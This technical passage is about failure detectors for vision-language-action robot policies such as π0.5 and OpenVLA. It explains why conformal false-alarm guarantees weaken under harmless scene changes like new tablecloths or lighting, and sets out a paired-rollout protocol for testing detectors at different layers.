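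Training may change visual features more in one policy than in another. Shi and colleagues compared features before and after robot training using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. In OpenVLA, the image features changed more than the text features. In π0.5, the text features changed more, so its image features may still resemble those of a generic encoder.

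### Where image, instruction and action combine

Features may also differ with layer depth, because a later layer can combine the image with the instruction and the planned action. Shi and colleagues traced how information moves between these by blocking attention between groups of tokens and measuring how often the policy still succeeded.

| Blocked connection | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal |
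|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 58.0% | 74.5% |
| Action tokens to image tokens | 0.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| Action tokens to text tokens | 39.0% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

π0.5's action tokens depend mainly on the image tokens, while OpenVLA's also need the text tokens. Text tokens here include formatting, such as the token that starts a new line. In π0.5, blocking only the words of the instruction cost 1.3 points on average over four task groups, so the fall to 39% on LIBERO-10 came largely from the formatting tokens.

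The instruction can still matter to π0.5, because image and instruction tokens exchange information in the backbone before the action expert uses them. When Shi and colleagues blocked that exchange, success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 11.5%. The image tokens probably take in information from the instruction and pass it to the action expert. If so, a monitor that averages π0.5's late image tokens may be using information about the goal as well as the scene.

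The LIBERO-10 results are a reason to interpret these experiments cautiously. Blocking the exchange reduced π0.5's success rate there to zero, but also cutting the action tokens off from the text raised it to 71.5%. Missing information can't explain why the larger cut did less damage. Blocking only the exchange probably put the text tokens into a state that never occurred in the action expert's training. Shi and colleagues also warn against equating the failures they induced with natural ones.

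*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also reports that vision dominates. Putting visual activations into episodes with an empty prompt produced actions almost identical to the originals (cosine similarity 0.999). Moving activations from one task to another failed in all of more than 528 pairs, and the paper concludes that the policies encode movements tied to a particular scene. Such features could shift considerably when the scene changes, even if the correct movement stays the same.

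π0.5 seems to use the image in a narrow range of layers. Blocking the action tokens' access to the image only in the layers around the most sensitive one was enough to cut success on LIBERO-10 to 4%, while OpenVLA's sensitive layers were more spread out. This makes the middle layers of π0.5 worth testing, but the layers needed to produce the action may not be the ones that best indicate failure.

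Research on language models gives another reason to test middle layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks and found that middle layers often gave better features than the last one. These tasks need a general summary of the text, while the last layer's features are used to predict the next token. Failure detection may not follow this pattern, since late layers did at least as well as middle ones in Park and colleagues' sweep of OpenVLA. None of these results measures how features from different depths respond to a harmless scene change.

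### Why the false-alarm guarantee stops holding

A conformal threshold relies on new successful rollouts resembling the calibration rollouts. If the calibration rollouts all used the same tablecloth and a new tablecloth raises every score, a successful rollout with the new one is more likely to exceed the threshold and trigger a false alarm.

Let $P$ be the distribution of peak scores for successes in the familiar scene and $Q$ the distribution for successes in the changed scene. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. Exceeding the threshold is one such event, so

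$$\text{false-alarm rate in the changed scene}\;\le\;\alpha+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$$

The bound on the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$ for every extraction point in the familiar scene, but in the changed scene it depends on how much the change moves the scores, which can differ between extraction points. Suppose peak scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives 5% false alarms. If the tablecloth raises every peak by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. It rises to 64% with a shift of two standard deviations and 91% with a shift of three.

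Monitors that read hidden states lose accuracy with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. *FailBench* (2026), an evaluation of thirteen failure detectors, calls calibration under such shifts "the open problem" for these monitors. *SAFECAST* recovers part of the lost accuracy by training the probe on rollouts with such changes, but builders can include only the changes they think of.

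### Running a harmless-change test

The test needs successful rollouts in which one thing about the scene has changed:

1. Calibrate every extraction point on successes in the familiar scene. Then freeze the thresholds, along with the means, covariances, pooling method and starting noise.
2. Choose new starting positions and run the policy from each of them in the familiar scene.
3. Run it again from the same positions after changing only the lighting, the background, the distracting objects or the camera. Use two or three strengths of each change.
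4. Keep the changed rollouts that still succeed, and compute the false-alarm rate of each extraction point on them at the frozen thresholds. Compare it with the rate on successes from step 2.
5. Compute detection rates on the changed rollouts that fail, at the same thresholds.

Changing one thing at a time shows what a feature is sensitive to. If the lighting and the tablecloth change together, an alarm could come from either. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) also separates changes made before a rollout from changes made during it, while keeping the task and success criterion the same. Changes made beforehand are easier to compare across rollouts, but turning off a light halfway through shows whether the score jumps at that moment.

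Pairing the rollouts matters because an unchanged success rate can hide changes in individual outcomes. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) sorts pairs by their outcomes in the clean and the altered scene. If $N_{S\to F}$ of $N$ pairs go from success to failure and $N_{F\to S}$ go from failure to success, the success rate falls by

$$\frac{N_{S\to F}-N_{F\to S}}{N}$$

If ten runs change from success to failure and ten change from failure to success, the success rate stays the same even though 20 outcomes differ. The pairs of runs that succeed in both scenes are the cleanest set for measuring false alarms. Some outcomes will also flip by chance, and repeating the runs in the unchanged scene gives a baseline for how often that happens.

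The builder has to run rollouts to find out whether a scene change is harmless, because the same kind of change can affect policies very differently. *HABIT* (2026) replaced the laboratory background behind the table with a picture of a nature scene. π0.5's success rate stayed at 65% for sorting waste and fell from 70% to 65% for storing food. In *Mask World Model* (2026), new tablecloths were the most disruptive change, and one policy succeeded in only 3.8% of trials with them and another in 27.5%. To collect 60 successes, a builder would need about 92 rollouts at a success rate of 65%, 218 at 27.5% and 1,600 at 3.8%.

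Using the same rollouts for every extraction point makes the comparison more precise. If $b$ of $n$ successes trigger an alarm only with feature A and $c$ only with feature B, the difference in false-alarm rates has a standard error of about

$$\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that among 60 successes, 15 trigger only A, 3 trigger only B and 9 trigger both. The false-alarm rates are then 40% for A and 20% for B, and the 20-point difference has a standard error of 6.6 points. Sixty successes are therefore enough to detect a large difference but not one of 5 points.

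A low false-alarm rate means little without step 5, because a score that never changes raises no false alarms. A high detection rate can also mislead, because a score that raises an alarm at every new tablecloth catches every failure on it. Computing the AUROC separately for each change avoids this problem by comparing failures and successes on the same tablecloth. If the AUROC is high but nearly every success triggers an alarm, the scores of successes and failures have shifted by a similar amount, so they still distinguish the two. Setting a new threshold from successes in the changed scenes can reduce the false alarms. If the AUROC is near 0.5, no threshold will help, and the builder needs a different feature or score.

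As a first check, the builder can replace the background in images of past successes and recompute the features, without running the robot again. The builder should also run the policy on the edited images. If its actions differ much from the original ones, the recorded success is weak evidence of what would have happened, and the builder needs to test that change with real rollouts. Camera changes are hard to imitate by editing images because they alter the perspective of the whole scene.

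### Published false-alarm rates in changed scenes

Of the studies discussed here, only the one by Agia and colleagues reports false-alarm rates for several features on successful rollouts in a changed scene. All three encoders produced false alarms on every one of those rollouts. This is evidence against the policy's encoder being safer, but it comes from one small policy and one kind of score.

Seligmann and colleagues' results on LIBERO-Plus do not show how a detector handles scene changes missing from its calibration data, because they drew their 100 calibration successes per task group from the same altered scenes as the test. On π0.5, their figures imply that the last-layer distance raised false alarms on 4% to 6% of successes, close to the 5% target, as expected from conformal calibration when the calibration rollouts contain the same changes. At those thresholds, the distance caught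 only 20% to 44% of failures. The paper describes the policies both as standard LIBERO models and as models fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data, so it is also unclear whether the changes were new to them.

A proper test could use the same rollouts. π0.5 succeeded in about 8,000 of them, and LIBERO-Plus varies the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position and other conditions. The test would set thresholds on ordinary LIBERO successes and report false alarms for each type of change, without further runs in the altered scenes.

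Mahato and Ren also have data suitable for this test. OpenVLA succeeded in all 100 rollouts with altered colours, so there were no failures to detect, but the rollouts could be used to count false alarms under harmless changes. They did not report that count. Their camera-jitter results give indirect evidence about the probe they trained on partly covered images. Its AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.725 when they added the steps of successful jittered rollouts to the negatives. Those steps must generally have scored lower than the negative steps from failed rollouts, so the probe was not responding only to the jitter. However, a few high scores in each successful rollout could still have set off false alarms.

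*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets its threshold on 20 successful rollouts with a green cup, then tests it on 30 successes and 20 failures with a black cup. This is the right order, though the test changes only one object. With 30 successes, a false-alarm rate of 10% has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so comparing extraction points would require more rollouts.

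The closest comparison of internal and external features on a current policy changes the instruction rather than the scene. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) redirects a VLA to a different goal and tests whether a monitor can detect when the policy goes wrong. A probe on layer 32 had an AUROC of 0.88, and a probe on external image and text features performed about the same (difference 0.02, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.06). When the policy followed the new instruction correctly, the false-alarm rate was 13%, against a target of 10%.
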